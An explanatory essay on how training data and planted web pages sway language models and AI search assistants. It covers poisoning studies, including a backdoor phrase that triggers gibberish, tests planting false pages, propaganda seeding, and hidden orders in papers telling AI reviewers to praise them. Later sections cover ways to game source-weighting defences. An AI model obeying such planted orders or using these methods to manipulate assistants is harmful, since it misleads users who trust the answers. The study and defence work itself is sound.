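Web addresses can affect a model's answers as well as its training. Gao and colleagues put different addresses before test questions. On one set of questions, their model got 60.9% right with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Addresses they invented to suit each test also helped slightly. A search engine that shows a model the address of each retrieved page may therefore give a small advantage to whoever registers a name that sounds factual.

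### When true and false text compete

The documents in Slocum's experiment all agreed, which rarely happens on the web. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, mixed true and false versions of 52 well-known facts and trained four Qwen models on nothing else. They varied the share of false statements:

| Share of statements that were false | Answers that followed the false version |
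|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for any share from half upwards, but its results show this only from 90%. When true and false statements were equally common, the models followed the false version less than a third of the time, probably because they had already learned the correct facts. A model would keep its original preference for a long stretch of training and then switch quickly. Churina and colleagues included several styles of writing, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts, but didn't test whether one style influenced the models more.

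In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a guessing game to test whether training changes a model's beliefs or only its answers. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country naming either the true capital or a false one, such as Berlin for France. A simple program then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and chose from eight cities the one that best fitted the answers.

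In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the models trained on false statements preferred the false one 96 to 100% of the time. But in the game, the program picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on the true statements. The game makes the effect look smaller because the program can correct any single wrong answer. The false training also caused other mistakes. Gemma-2-9B picked the false capital 10.3 points more often, but its overall accuracy fell by 26.4 points, and its answers were often a mixture that fitted neither capital.

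These models had therefore only partly come to believe the false capitals, which fits Slocum's finding about variety. Training on a thousand short statements of a fact can change a model's answer to a direct question, but varied documents are better at changing how the model uses the fact.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed with neutral text so that the passages made up 1.76% of the total. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

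The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text alone and three of 36 after corrected versions of the posts. Most of the prompts behind these assertions never mentioned arson. The count ranged from two to eight out of 12 across training runs, so the exact rate is uncertain. The models often failed to reproduce the figure of 183 but still repeated the story. When the researchers changed the number in the training text to 24, the misleading wording about arrests still produced the false claim. A reader who checks only a model's figures could miss this kind of influence.

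### How much could one author change?

An experiment on sabotage used the fewest documents of any in this research. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which a particular phrase was followed by gibberish. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when trained on 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

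Souly and colleagues used 250 articles to teach models a reaction to a phrase that appeared nowhere else, so no other text taught a different reaction. A claim about religion or vaccines competes with millions of documents, so their result doesn't show that 250 articles can make a model believe something. In a related test, where the phrase made the model switch to German, further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the effect.

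| Aim | Documents added | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a phrase (Souly) | 250 | Full training from scratch | Worked at every model size |
| A false story about bushfires (Tian and Rizoiu) | 100 short passages | 1.76% of a short further training | In 15 of 36 answers |
| A plausible false claim (Slocum) | 2,000–10,000 | Further training, mixed equally with web pages | Belief emerged |
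| Better choices by AI systems (Tice) | About 2,800 per test question | 1% of full training | Bad choices fell from 45% to 9% |

These numbers can't be compared directly, because the experiments measured different things and mixed the documents with very different proportions of other text. In the second and third rows, the new documents were also among the last text the model was trained on. A blog post that enters training early, among trillions of other tokens, may have much less effect.

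The last row comes from Tice and colleagues, who used 7.5 million documents, far more than any author could write. The effect extended to questions that none of the documents covered, where bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. The documents about badly behaved AI made no difference on those questions. Tice and colleagues also trained a model without most of the web's existing discussion of AI, and it made bad choices 31% of the time instead of 45%. So ordinary writers had collectively influenced the model without trying to, though one person's contribution to about 46 billion tokens of such text would be tiny.

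The quantities are more manageable for a specific claim. Two thousand documents of 500 tokens each contain roughly 750,000 words, which would take an author more than 14 years to write at 1,000 words a week. But Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model, so generating 2,000 would cost $4 at most. The author would still have to get them into the training data, and developers remove much low-quality and near-duplicate text. Varied documents should get past a search for duplicates more easily than copies, and they also implant a claim more deeply.

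Scott Alexander's worry that a single essay disappears in the mass therefore looks right for subjects that many people have written about, but less convincing for a new product or an obscure technical question. When few other texts mention a subject, the number of documents may matter more than their share of the data, as it did for Souly's phrase. Nobody seems to have tested this for factual claims in full training. A test using a few hundred documents about invented products would be worthwhile.

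These experiments give the filter's manufacturer no reason to write "expert-reviewed" on her pages for the sake of training. Her best chance is for many other people to report the K2's test result in their own words, which would provide the variety and agreement that worked in the experiments. A dishonest competitor can imitate that with generated pages. His false figure may be just as easy to implant, because Slocum and colleagues found that the best predictor of success was how plausible the model already rated the claim, and a model with no information about his filter has no basis for rating 99% less plausible than 92%.

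## Planted pages and audits of deployed assistants

An experiment that gives a model its documents can't show whether a commercial assistant would find a false page on the open web. To test this, some researchers and journalists have published false pages and then asked assistants about them. Others have recorded which pages assistants cite in ordinary answers.

### An invented engineering concept

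*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful planting test. It covered ten assistants that search the web, four built mainly for English speakers (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six for Chinese speakers. The researchers first asked the assistants 120 questions to find which websites each cited most. In April 2026, they published 27 articles on nine frequently cited platforms that accept posts from the public.

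The articles covered a made-up engineering method called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up names and figures, such as a 94.7% reduction in a fuel tank problem. The researchers had checked that these details were not already in the assistants' answers or in search results, so any that later appeared in an answer had almost certainly come from the articles. The researchers asked every assistant five questions per topic each day for a week.

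| Topic | Assistants that cited the articles | Answers citing them, from the first citation on | Answers containing a planted detail, from the first citation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Southern's (2026) Search Engine Journal article, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that all four English-language assistants cited the invented concept but mostly did not cite the articles on the other two topics. DeepSeek cited none of the articles, and Qwen cited only those on the other two topics.

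The percentages in the table overstate how well planting worked, because they exclude assistants that never cited a planted article and cover a period starting on a day chosen because it had a citation. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a planted detail. If the answers were spread evenly over the topics, about 39% of the answers about the concept cited a planted article, compared with 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the programmers.

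A planted detail in an answer doesn't show that the assistant endorsed it either. An answer that mentioned the protocol and warned that only a few recent posts described it would still count as repeating the detail. Perplexity cited the articles on the concept in 37% of its answers after the first citation but never repeated a planted detail.

Liu and colleagues then tried ten more invented topics, including a toy, a bookstore and a theme park, with three posts each. Nine topics worked on at least one assistant, and 32.4% of all answers cited a post. The tenth, a scented storage box, failed on all of them, apparently because the assistants misread its name and searched for something else.

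Every article in the main test had at least three signs of authority, such as statistics, quotations or references. The protocol's signs of authority came from a white paper by a nonexistent "Stellar Orbit Fluid Dynamics Institute". The assistants repeated such claims, so citing an invented institute doesn't prevent them from using a page. The test can't show whether citing one helps, because it had no matching articles without signs of authority.

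The choice of site made a clear difference. Five tests about little-known travel destinations each compared an article on a site that assistants often cited with a similar article on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. No assistant used the articles on one rarely cited site until there were 20 of them, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week.

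Even when the engine has verified a page's web address, the address identifies who wrote the page only if one organisation controls the whole site. On a platform where anyone can post, it identifies only the host. Liu and colleagues judged that ordinary users could publish on eight of the ten sites that a typical assistant cited most. A model that trusts such a site because of its good record may therefore be trusting someone who has only just joined.

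After 11 days the researchers deleted the articles and kept questioning the assistants. Citations fell, but some assistants still cited the deleted pages four days later. A correction at the source therefore takes time to reach users.

The researchers avoided topics in health, finance and politics so as not to mislead anyone. Assistants may filter sources more strictly on those topics, so the results could overstate how easily someone could plant a false medical claim.

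### Hot dogs, deodorant and a fake disease

Journalists and marketers have run smaller tests. BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A rival reporter, Katie Notopoulos, then published a page that ranked her first, but it failed. Germain thinks his page had an advantage because his BBC article and several blogs had repeated the claim while explaining that it was false.

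If he is right, reports of a hoax can strengthen it, because an engine that counts pages on a subject without checking what they conclude will treat a debunking as support. But this is one failed attempt with several possible explanations, including that Germain's page was there first.

Marketer Deana Burke made up a deodorant brand. She bought a domain for $11.25 and built a three-page website in about an hour, according to *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*. She also published a low-quality article about the brand on a newsletter platform. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that three weeks later, ChatGPT and other assistants were recommending the deodorant, sometimes ahead of brands in clinical trials.

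Germain and Burke both succeeded using their own websites, whereas Liu and colleagues had failed with 40 articles. Burke waited three times as long as Liu's team, and Germain is a journalist with an established name. People also tend to publicise tests that work, so we can't infer the success rate from a collection of such stories.

In 2024, researchers posted studies of a fake disease called bixonimania. The studies named a nonexistent university and included the warning "this entire paper is made up". Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT nevertheless described the disease as real within weeks, according to Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease and it didn't take long*, and some peer-reviewed articles cited the studies. The speed suggests that the assistants found the studies by searching, since training a new model usually takes longer. A search engine that gives the model only a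 few passages may have left the warning out.

Assistants can avoid presenting a fake paper's claims as fact. The Decoder describes a parody paper about "Kyloren syndrome", named after a Star Wars character. Google presented the syndrome as a medical fact, but ChatGPT's search noted that it came from a satirical article, and Perplexity didn't cite the paper.

### The official version against an "investigation"

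Most of these tests gave assistants only one account of the subject. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) made them choose between competing accounts. He works for Ahrefs, which sells software for tracking what assistants say about brands. He invented a maker of luxury paperweights, gave it a website, and asked eight AI products 56 questions with false premises, such as which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

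He then added an official FAQ that denied the rumours, along with three false accounts elsewhere that contradicted the FAQ and one another. These were a glossy blog post, a supposed insider's answers on Reddit, and an "investigation" that exposed some of the other falsehoods and then added new ones. When he asked the questions again, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37 to 39% of their answers. The two ChatGPT models did so in under 7% of theirs and cited the FAQ in 84%.

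The investigation was the most successful of the three. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all adopted its invented founder and its warehouse in Portland. Makosiewicz thinks that correcting obvious falsehoods made it look trustworthy. It was also the most specific, and it supplied the production figures that the FAQ declined to give, so an assistant looking for a number will find one only there.

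Makosiewicz counts an answer as correct if it follows the FAQ, but that is a questionable standard. A company that denies facing a lawsuit is the party with the most to lose, and a real investigation would often deserve more weight than its denial. The FAQ was right here only because he decided it was. The assistants should have noticed that nobody else had reported any of the investigation's facts and that its anonymous author could have made them up.

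His results for Claude are hard to interpret. It kept saying that the brand didn't exist, even though the brand had a website. He reached most of the products through their APIs, and Claude may not have been able to see the pages. If so, we can't tell from its answers how it weighs sources.

### What a data void is

Most successful plantings exploited a data void, a question that few reliable pages address, so whoever writes about it first supplies the answer. No page mentioned the Cactus Gravity Protocol before April 2026, so an engine that searched for it would find the planted articles or nothing. Many people had already written about AI and junior programmers, and the made-up statistic on that topic reached only three answers.

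That comparison doesn't prove that the void made the difference because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the topics also differed in what the questions asked for. The keyboard was as new as the protocol, but a question about which keyboard to buy can be answered with real keyboards, so the invented one had to compete with them.

A planted page shows that an assistant can repeat a falsehood, but the number of people misled depends on how many ask about the topic, and hardly anyone asks about most of the topics used in these tests. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for hot-dog-eating journalists is a flat line.

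Some data voids involve topics that people still search for. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its official website disappeared after another company absorbed it. Customers kept looking for the brand, and fraudulent copies of the shop no longer had to outrank the real one. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended such copies when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags.

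A lack of independent reports is stronger evidence against a claim when a true claim would probably have been reported. Suppose a real eating contest among well-known journalists would have produced at least one independent report 90% of the time. Finding none is then ten times as likely if the contest never happened, so a claim that started at 50% should drop to about 9%. For an obscure claim, finding no reports matters much less. If only one genuine filter test in ten gets any outside coverage, finding none lowers a 50% claim to just 47%. An assistant that treated every uncorroborated claim as false would therefore reject most honest small manufacturers as well as the hoaxers.

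### Paid campaigns

Companies already sell this kind of visibility. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao, a Chinese assistant, cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. This was a single purchase, so it can't show how often vendors succeed, but it documents every step from the payment to Doubao's answer.

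Chinese media have reported on a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package, according to The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The campaign used AI to write large numbers of articles and published them through thousands of accounts. During those six months, the company appeared at the top when users asked various assistants to recommend boiler brands. Nobody seems to have recorded where it ranked beforehand, so it is unknown how much the campaign contributed, and the quality of the boilers may also have helped.

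Companies can often influence assistants without hidden accounts. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and in about 44% of cases it cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first. Such a ranking is self-praise, since almost any company would put itself first whether or not it deserved to. The rest of the page can still be useful, for example for identifying competitors.

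### Pro-Russian sites in chatbot answers

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It put each claim to them as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's own pages. Because the sites have few human readers, NewsGuard and others suspected that the sites' operators were writing for AI, a practice that critics call "LLM grooming".

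Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Their test of four chatbots found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to the network in 8%, and most of those answers included a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. The references appeared mainly when a question was so narrow that reliable outlets hadn't covered it. They concluded that gaps in coverage explain the citations better than successful manipulation does.

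The two rates differ partly because the tests used different questions. NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to promote, and a third of its prompts asked for help spreading them. That is a reasonable stress test, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users see propaganda. The other researchers' test was small and used different questions and chatbots, so it doesn't refute NewsGuard's 33%.

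The two explanations are also compatible, since a data void explains why an assistant cites a propaganda site and seeding explains why someone published the page. An operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about claims that nobody else covers. Researchers can't tell from citations alone what the operator intended, but the two explanations call for different remedies. If voids are the problem, reliable pages on the same narrow claims should displace the propaganda. If the network has changed what models learned in training, the claims should also appear when search is off. Researchers could test both predictions by asking assistants about matched claims, half of them well covered elsewhere, with search on and off.

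### Orders to AI readers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review in 17 research papers from 14 institutions, mostly in computer science. The authors had hidden the instructions from human readers. A co-author of one paper defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI even though many conferences forbid this.

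That defence would be more convincing if the instruction only exposed the use of AI, for example by asking for an unusual word. An order to praise the paper benefits its author whenever the trap works. Neither instruction is evidence about the research, so neither should affect the verdict.

Commercial pages contain such orders too, including a small number of the llms.txt files that Common Crawl examined. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* showed in 2024 that text written to manipulate a model could influence recommendations from Bing and Perplexity. Finding an order in a document proves that someone tried to influence a model, but to know whether it worked, researchers have to compare the model's answer with one based on the same document without the order. The count of seventeen papers is a minimum, because a search finds only the kinds of hidden text it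 looks for.

### Different engines, different sources

Audits of what assistants cite can measure frequency, which planting tests can't. They usually measure agreement between two lists of sources with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources the lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. If two answers cite ten pages each and have four in common, the index is 4/16, or 0.25.

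*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries and found an average index below 0.2. If the lists are equally long, the systems shared fewer than a third of their sources. Ordinary search was more likely to retrieve popular sites and those of governments and universities. Liu and colleagues found similarly low agreement among their ten assistants, with an average index of 0.20 for the 20 sites each cited most.

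Some of this disagreement is chance, because even a single engine's sources vary when a question is repeated. Martinez reports that Schulte and colleagues followed four engines for 45 days and found an index of 0.34 to 0.42 between one day's sources and another's, or slightly more than half in common. Repeating a question within 24 hours gave about the same result, so most of the variation came from the engines' randomness rather than changes on the web. An index of 0.2 between two engines should therefore be compared with about 0.4 rather than 1.

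Recommendations vary in the same way. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which about half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. Some models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs. A company learns very little from checking once whether an assistant recommends it. Schulte and colleagues suggest seven or eight repetitions as a starting point, though this figure comes from a small set of Swiss queries.

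Several assistants favour their owners' sites too strongly for the pattern to be chance. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, gave 26% of its citations to ByteDance's own sites, 13.5 times the share that other assistants gave them. Baidu's Wenxin and Tencent's Yuanbao also favoured their owners' sites, and Google's generative systems retrieved Google-owned content more often than its ordinary search did. The cause can't be determined from the audits, and a company may simply index its own sites more thoroughly. But a source's ownership has no bearing on whether its claims are true, so users of different assistants can get different evidence for reasons unrelated to its quality.

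Many researchers collect answers through a company's programming interface because it is easier to automate than the public app. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that the interface matched ChatGPT's citations more often by website than by exact page. It is therefore a better guide to which publishers ChatGPT favours than to whether a particular page reaches users.

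### Does the cited page support the claim?

A citation looks like attested information because the reader can open the page and check. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang checked citations from Bing Chat, Perplexity and two other early AI search engines. Martinez reports that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

An unsupported sentence may still be true. The model may have learned the fact in training and then cited a page on roughly the right subject. But the citation misleads anyone who counts it as evidence, and it credits the page's author with a claim she never made.

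The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether assistants could identify the source of a text. It took excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for the article, the publisher and the URL. Google could find each article within its first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Computing's *AI search engines plagued by inaccuracy*. Columbia Journalism Review reports that they often invented links or cited a copy on another site, and that the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

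These tools date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates probably don't apply to current assistants. The task was also unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. But citing a copy instead of the original makes sources harder to judge. If three assistants cite three copies of one article, a user may mistake the copies for independent reports.

Assistants also cite pages that AI wrote. Liu and colleagues drafted their planted articles with ChatGPT and edited them by hand, and ChatGPT was among the assistants that cited them. An AI-written page can be accurate, but if it only repeats what a model already produced, its agreement with the model adds no evidence. The planting tests show that assistants cite AI-written pages, but not how often. Measuring the rate in ordinary answers would require reliably recognising AI-written text, which is difficult once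 someone has edited it.

### Sudden drops

How often an assistant cites a source can change within days. Reddit received 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026 and 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, according to figures from the tracking company Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026).

A rise in ChatGPT's total citations would explain this drop in Reddit's share only if ChatGPT had cited more than seven times as many pages as before. Either ChatGPT largely stopped citing Reddit or Promptwatch's software stopped detecting the citations. Promptwatch thinks the first is more likely but hasn't ruled out the second. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* adds that an earlier, similar drop turned out to have an unrelated cause.

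News publishers were affected next. In November, Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen, by 90% in the worst case, while their Google rankings held steady. The steady rankings suggest that the publishers' pages hadn't become worse or harder to find. But they are weak evidence about ChatGPT, because Chen and Koudas found that generative engines cite mostly from the top of their own rankings, which differ from Google's.

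Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, describes data from October in which government health agencies, research sites and regulators rose in ChatGPT's American citations and explanatory sites fell. OpenAI may have deliberately moved towards sources that strangers can't post on, but a change in what users ask or in how the search software ranks pages could also explain the data. An outside audit can date such a change but can't determine its cause unless OpenAI discloses what it altered.

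For an author, the drops mean that a measured advantage may not last. Liu and colleagues used citations they collected only weeks earlier to choose where to publish. Someone who followed their list a year later might be writing for sites that assistants no longer cite.

### From citations to visits

Few audits track what users do after they read an assistant's answer. Watanabe and Nakayashiki's study is an exception, measuring visits from ChatGPT to one website. Visits also rose for pages the owners had not changed, which makes it hard to tell how much the changes helped. An analysis that allowed for the growth on unchanged pages still found a benefit from the changes.

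The researchers then ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with start dates on which nobody had changed anything. If the method is sound and the changes mattered, the real date should stand out. Ordinary fluctuations would produce an effect as large as the real date's about one time in six, so it didn't stand out enough.

The changes may still have worked, since a single site gets too few visits for a study to detect anything but a large effect. A stronger study would adapt a random half of several hundred pages on many sites and compare visits to both halves over the same months. Any change in ChatGPT's popularity or its choice of sources would then affect both halves alike. The owners would also need to record what they changed on each page, because a rise in visits after adding new test results would mean something different from a rise after adding the words "expert-reviewed".

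## Rules for weighting sources, and how each can be gamed

An assistant that retrieves several pages needs a source-weighting policy, which is a rule for deciding how much each page should influence its answer. The main candidates are to judge only the argument, go by the source's reputation, discount text that looks written for machines, count independent sources, check the claims the conclusion depends on, and favour signed documents.

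An invented search helps to compare them. A user asks whether the K2 filter really removes 99% of lead, and the engine retrieves five pages:

| Page | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A newspaper, a large retailer and a home magazine | The same press release from the manufacturer, which claims 99% |
| A polished page on a new website | "Verified by experts: 99% of lead removed", with no expert named |
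| A plain page by an unknown engineer | Readings from three filters, credited to North Laboratory's report 114 |

The engineer's water contained 50 micrograms of lead per litre before filtering and 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 afterwards. If these readings are genuine, the right answer is 92%. A model that only counted pages would answer 99%, because four of the five pages give that figure.

### Judging only the argument

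A model can ignore who wrote a page and how it looks, and weigh only the reasons and data. An engine could enforce this by removing names, credentials, labels and formatting before the model reads the text. This rule is appealing because a sound argument is equally sound whoever makes it. An unknown author's argument could outweigh a famous author's on the day she publishes it, and labeling a page "verified" would have no effect because the model would never see the label.

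In the example, four pages assert 99% without evidence, and the plain page gives readings that the model can average. It answers 92%.

But anyone can invent a table of readings in a minute. If the owner of the polished page added 30 false readings, a model that looked only at content would see more data for 99% than for 92%. Removing names makes the false readings harder to catch, because the model can no longer look up the laboratory.

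Arguments are just as easy to produce in bulk. If a model wrongly accepts 2% of the bad arguments it reads, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 different ones is 87%.

The rule is also unfair to people who know something but don't argue for it. A regulator's recall notice may be one sentence long, and a witness can often report only what she saw.

### Following a source's reputation

Reputation takes time to build and is damaging to lose, so it is harder to fake than a label. The simplest way to use reputation is to multiply a page's relevance to the question by a fixed score for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this on 120 health documents. The share of suitable documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%.

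That test assumed metadata would identify the weak sources. If the engine takes a page's type from the page itself, an author can call her blog a medical journal and get the higher score.

Suppose the engine gives the newspaper a weight of 0.9, the magazine 0.7, the retailer 0.6 and the two unknown sites 0.2 each. The 99% figure then gets a total weight of 2.4, and the 92% figure gets 0.2. The newspaper didn't check this story, even though it earned its reputation by checking stories.

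The easiest way to exploit the rule is to get text onto a trusted site. Liu and colleagues planted articles and showed that this is easy on platforms where anyone can post.

This rule hurts honest newcomers most. Martinez describes a study of 112 start-ups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them, but mentioned them in answer to only 3.32% of general questions about their category. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT weighs reputation, since established products may be better or more widely discussed.

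### Knowledge-Based Trust

Links and popularity measure how well known a source is, which isn't the same as how often it is right. Google researchers tried to measure accuracy directly. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, scored websites by the facts they stated:

1. Software extracts simple facts from each page, such as a person and her nationality.
2. Every source starts with the same assumed accuracy, for example 80%.
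3. The method estimates which facts are true, giving more weight to accurate sources.
4. It re-estimates each source's accuracy as the average probability of the facts it states.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

If a source has accuracy A and there are n possible wrong answers, its statement multiplies the odds of its answer against any particular rival by

nA / (1 − A).

With ten possible wrong answers, a source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer against any other by 190, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 15. Two independent 60% sources that agree multiply the odds by 225, so they slightly outweigh a 95% source that contradicts them. If one of the two copied the other, the chance that their answer is right, rather than the 95% source's, drops from 54% to 7%.

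The method also has to separate a website's mistakes from those of the extraction software. In the paper's example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. From these pages, five extraction programs together return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. The method breaks the tie by learning which programs are unreliable.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers examined 100 random websites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5, so the method can find accurate sites that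 few people link to.

Most of the sites that failed this inspection had earned their scores with trivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for example, can be right thousands of times by stating that each film is in Hindi. An attacker could easily exploit this by copying 1,000 correct facts from an encyclopedia and adding one lie. The site would be 99.9% accurate, so the lie would be given more weight. Dong and colleagues propose giving less weight to trivial and off-topic facts, which would make the attack harder.

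A small site may have no score, because the researchers required at least five correctly extracted facts. Only 5.6 million of 26 million websites met this standard, and the engineer's page, with its one table, might not. The method would also penalize an author who is right when most other sources are wrong, because it would count her correct statements as errors.

### Discounting text written for machines

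An author who writes for models usually wants something from them, so a model could give less weight to pages that look optimised. This rule works best against crude manipulation. Martinez describes a benchmark that tried two simple detectors, one looking for suspicious words and one for text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict. In most settings, at least one detector caught adversarial text, but some ordinary rewrites meant to increase visibility passed both.

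An author can get around the rule by asking a language model to make her page sound natural. In the example, a model following the rule would discount the polished page for its summary boxes and labels but not the press release, which reads like ordinary news, so it would answer 99%. It might even discount the engineer's table, because a bare table is easy for software to read.

The rule can penalise more honest pages than manipulative ones. Suppose 10% of pages are manipulative, and a detector flags 70% of these and 30% of honest pages. Out of 100 pages, it flags seven manipulative and 27 honest ones, so 79% of the flagged pages are honest. These honest pages would include software documentation, pages with clear headings for people who use screen readers, and the sites of small firms whose website builder adds the markup. A strict filter for promotional text also hurts small publishers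 legitimately describing their products, as Martinez points out, while a lax one favours whoever can publish the most.

Martinez's four tests for legitimate optimisation apply instead to what the rewriting does. The rewritten text should keep the facts and their qualifications accurate, use evidence that readers can verify, contain no instructions to the model, and disclose any commercial purpose without inventing faults in competitors.

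Moving the K2's test result to the first paragraph passes all four. The polished page fails on evidence, because nobody can verify an unnamed expert's review. The three copies of the press release fail on disclosure if the sites present it as their own reporting. The engineer's page passes unless he secretly sells a rival filter.

These tests work well for an author deciding what to publish or an investigator with access to records. A model that sees only the finished page can apply just one of them with any confidence, which is to check the text for orders. To apply the others, it needs an earlier version of the page, the original evidence or information about who owns the site.

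### Counting independent sources

Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence, but the engine has to work out which sources are independent. A good way to do this is to look for shared mistakes. If two sites give the same wrong capital for France, their answers probably have a common origin, whereas two sites that give the correct capital may have done so independently.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a calculation in 2009. It depends on how often independent sources are wrong, how many wrong answers are possible, and how much of its data a copier copies. With values of 20%, ten and 80%, the formula gives these factors:

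| What two sources do | Effect on the odds that they are connected by copying |
|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | Multiplied by 40 |
| Give different answers | Divided by 5 |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that two sites are connected. If they agree on five true answers, that chance rises to 22%. If one of the five shared answers is false, it rises to 90% instead.

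Identifying the copiers and identifying the false answers each depend on the other, so the method alternates between them, as Knowledge-Based Trust does with facts and accuracy. In the paper's example, five databases list where five computer scientists work, and only one database is entirely right. Two of the other four copied a third with few changes, so a majority vote gives the wrong workplace for three of the scientists. Ignoring the copiers' votes corrects two of these answers, and giving more weight to accurate databases corrects the last.

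On the filter question, the engine can easily merge the three identical press releases. The polished page is harder because it gives the same figure in different words. If the 99% figure is false, the formula raises the chance that the two pages are connected from 10% to 82%, but if the figure is true, only to 12%. The engine would therefore need to compare other facts on the two pages to avoid assuming the answer. The 99% figure wins by two to one if the polished page is treated as independent, but the vote is tied if the page is recognised as a copy.

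A forger can exploit the formula by making copies disagree about details that don't matter. Two sites that share four true answers and one false one have a 90% chance of being connected. Two harmless disagreements, such as different dates for the same product launch, lower that chance to 27%. A language model can easily add such disagreements to every copy.

In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) made the search for copiers 100 to 1,000 times faster, so speed is less of an obstacle than it was. But they worked with structured data, where software can compare answers field by field. Prose is harder because software must first work out what each page claims.

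Merging copies also removes the effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues measured, but requiring corroboration penalises anyone who reports something first, such as a journalist with an exclusive story or a laboratory that runs the only test of a filter, even when they are right.

### When agreement becomes the filter

Some defences reward agreement without asking where it came from. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the observation that a planted document usually resembles the question very closely, because its author wants the engine to retrieve it, but has less in common with the other results. Their system works as follows:

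1. The engine retrieves ten documents instead of five.
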